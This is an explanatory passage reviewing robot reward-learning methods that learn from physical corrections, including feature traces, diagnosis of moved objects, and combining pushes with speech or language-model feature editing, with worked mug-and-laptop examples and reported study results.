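In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature. When β̂ falls below a threshold, the robot requests several feature traces, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about the laptop, the person starts with the mug directly above the laptop and moves the mug away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in different directions and from different heights.

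A small neural network learns a function φ that assigns each state of the arm and its surroundings a value between 0 and 1. The training treats every trace as a series of comparisons between an earlier state s and a later state s′, and models the probability that s has more of the feature as

P(s > s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Training adjusts φ to make the earlier state in each pair likely to rank higher. It also encourages similar values across the starting points of different traces, and similar values across their end points. If someone can't start where the feature is strongest or finish where it is absent, they can rate those points from 0 to 10 instead.

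A few traces provide a lot of training data because every pair of states in a trace is a training example. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 states, which gives 741 pairs each. Ten such traces give about 7,500 pairs, including the comparisons between their ends.

The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of 0 and returns to the push it could not explain. In the mug example, suppose the new feature is nearness to the laptop, which falls by 0.03 for each centimetre that waypoints 2, 3 and 4 move sideways. The first push moved them by 8, 6 and 4 centimetres, so the feature count falls by 0.54. Bobu and colleagues use the single-feature rule, which here updates only the laptop weight because closeness to the table changed by just 0.24. With α = 0.5, the laptop weight becomes −0.27, and the table weight stays the same even though the push accidentally lowered the mug.

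#### Results from experts and other users

An expert first taught a JACO arm six features, including distance from the table, keeping a cup upright, and keeping away from a person. With enough traces, the learned features were much more accurate than untrained networks. The network was less successful with the most complicated feature, which penalized passing between two objects, but it still learned the general shape.

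The researchers then compared the method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which learned a reward from whole demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. Feature traces produced more accurate rewards for every amount of data tested (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), even though the demonstrations contained more states on average. The learned rewards also led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions.

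However, the researchers had to help the network choose its inputs. The full input had 27 dimensions, covering the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the arm's hand. The network learned accidental correlations when given both positions and orientations, so the reported results use only one or the other. A person at home who wanted the cup upright would not know to tell the robot to ignore positions.

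The user study took place in a simulator because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Twelve people with technical backgrounds used a cursor to drag a virtual arm, giving ten traces for each of three features. The features learned from these traces were far more accurate than untrained features (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than those learned from experts' traces (p = 0.0964). But the researchers told participants which features to teach, and experts supplied the pushes that set the weights. The study therefore didn't test whether people who push a robot for their own reasons can then work out how to teach it what they meant.

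People may not know how to demonstrate some features, such as comfort, an example Bobu and colleagues mention. Traces can also be ambiguous, as Ngui and colleagues found when a cup stood beside the laptop. Giving ten traces takes time, so the robot may have to finish its current task later.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach so that a person can teach the robot before a task. The person teaches each feature with its own traces, then gives demonstrations that show how to combine the features. This avoids interrupting the robot, but the person has to anticipate which features will matter.

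### A missing feature or an object that has moved

A robot that has learned to avoid a laptop in one place may fail to recognise the problem when the laptop is somewhere else. If a person then pushed it away from the laptop, the robot would have low confidence in the correction and ask for traces of a feature it had already learned. Repeating this would fill the reward with near-duplicate features. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) adds a test to prevent this.

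The robot first works out how far each object has moved since training. When it can't explain a push near a moved object, it shifts its planned path and the deformed path back by the distance the object moved, toward the object's old position. It calculates each feature's value along the shifted paths and re-estimates β̂. If one feature now explains the push, the robot concludes that the feature belongs to the moved object, shifts the feature to the object's new position, and updates that feature's weight. If no feature explains the push, it asks for new traces.

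Lourenço and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated JACO arm that has learned features for a laptop and a vase. After the laptop moves, a person pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position.

| Feature count | Planned path | Deformed path |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, at the real position | 0 | 0 |
| Vase, at the real position | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop, after shifting the paths | 20.13 | 18.6 |
| Vase, after shifting the paths | 0 | 0 |

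At the real position, the push changes neither feature count. After the shift, it lowers the laptop count but leaves the vase count at 0. Keeping the vase count at 0 takes no push, so all of the person's effort appears unnecessary under the vase feature. Lowering the laptop count by the observed amount takes a push at least as large as the one the person made. The robot therefore updates the weight on the laptop feature.

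The laptop and vase were far apart in training, which made the diagnosis easy. Lourenço and colleagues introduce the problem with a harder case, in which the vase had been standing on the laptop. If both features had been strong in the same place, both could have explained the push. Lourenço and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the person when the answer is ambiguous. They demonstrated the method only in simulation, where a person applied torques with a cursor, and it still requires a threshold for what counts as high confidence.

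### Saying what the push was for

A person who pushes the mug away from the laptop could also say "keep it away from my laptop", which is much quicker than giving ten traces. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines pushes with speech. A language model receives the person's words, the change in feature counts and the current weights. It identifies which features the person is talking about and proposes a change to each of their weights, with a confidence rating for each change.

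The robot gives the weights of unmentioned features a prior with a very small variance, so a push can hardly move them. It treats the language model's proposal as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. For a single weight, combining these assumptions with the ordinary push likelihood gives

θ̂′ = θ̂ + (ΔΦ + δ/s) / (1/v + 1/s)

where v is the variance of the prior, δ is the change the language model proposes, and s is the variance of that proposal. If the words are vague, s is large and the update is close to the ordinary vΔΦ. If they are precise, the weight moves nearly all the way to the proposed value.

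In the mug example, the language model could mark closeness to the table as irrelevant. If this cut v from 0.5 to 0.005, the first laptop push would raise the weight on closeness to only about 0.001. Speech would prevent the mistake without relying on how efficient the push was. But QuickLAP can only change the weights of features the robot already has, so the mug would still pass over the laptop.

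Abi Nader and colleagues report that their method reduced errors in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from physical input alone and with simpler ways of combining it with speech. They tested it on robotic manipulation and simulated driving. Participants also found the method easier to understand, but in the driving study they made physical corrections by turning a gaming steering wheel rather than pushing a robot arm.

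*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language to change the features themselves. Its method, FLEX, gives a person's remark to a language model, which can make three kinds of edit:

- *Add* a feature that the robot lacks, by writing the code that computes it.
- *Generalise* a feature that is too narrow, such as by extending one about laptops to all electronic devices.
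- *Mask* a feature that is irrelevant to the task.

The paper compares FLEX with an earlier method that can only add features. In small navigation tasks, the earlier method achieved a normalised reward of 1.00, the best possible, when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it needed to generalise an existing one. The paper reports that FLEX achieved consistently higher rewards than the alternatives in tests that included a simulated Franka arm and a study with real people's remarks and demonstrations on a real robot.

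A robot can also generalise too far from one remark. Someone who wants coffee kept away from an open laptop may not mind it passing over a calculator, and an unnecessary detour around the calculator would give them another reason to push. FLEX uses remarks only to decide which features matter. It learns how much they matter from demonstrations, so it hasn't been tested on physical pushes.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), if a feature varies widely across someone's demonstrations, the robot treats it as poorly specified, names it and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. This produced a better learned reward than asking at random, but it helps only with features the robot already has, and it too relies on demonstrations.

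In the mug example, a robot could combine parts of these methods. A language model could write the laptop feature from one sentence, and the robot could then reuse the original push to set the feature's weight, as it does after feature traces. Neither QuickLAP nor FLEX tests this combination. In a 15-second motion, the robot would have only a few seconds to create the feature, locate the laptop and replan before the mug passed over it.
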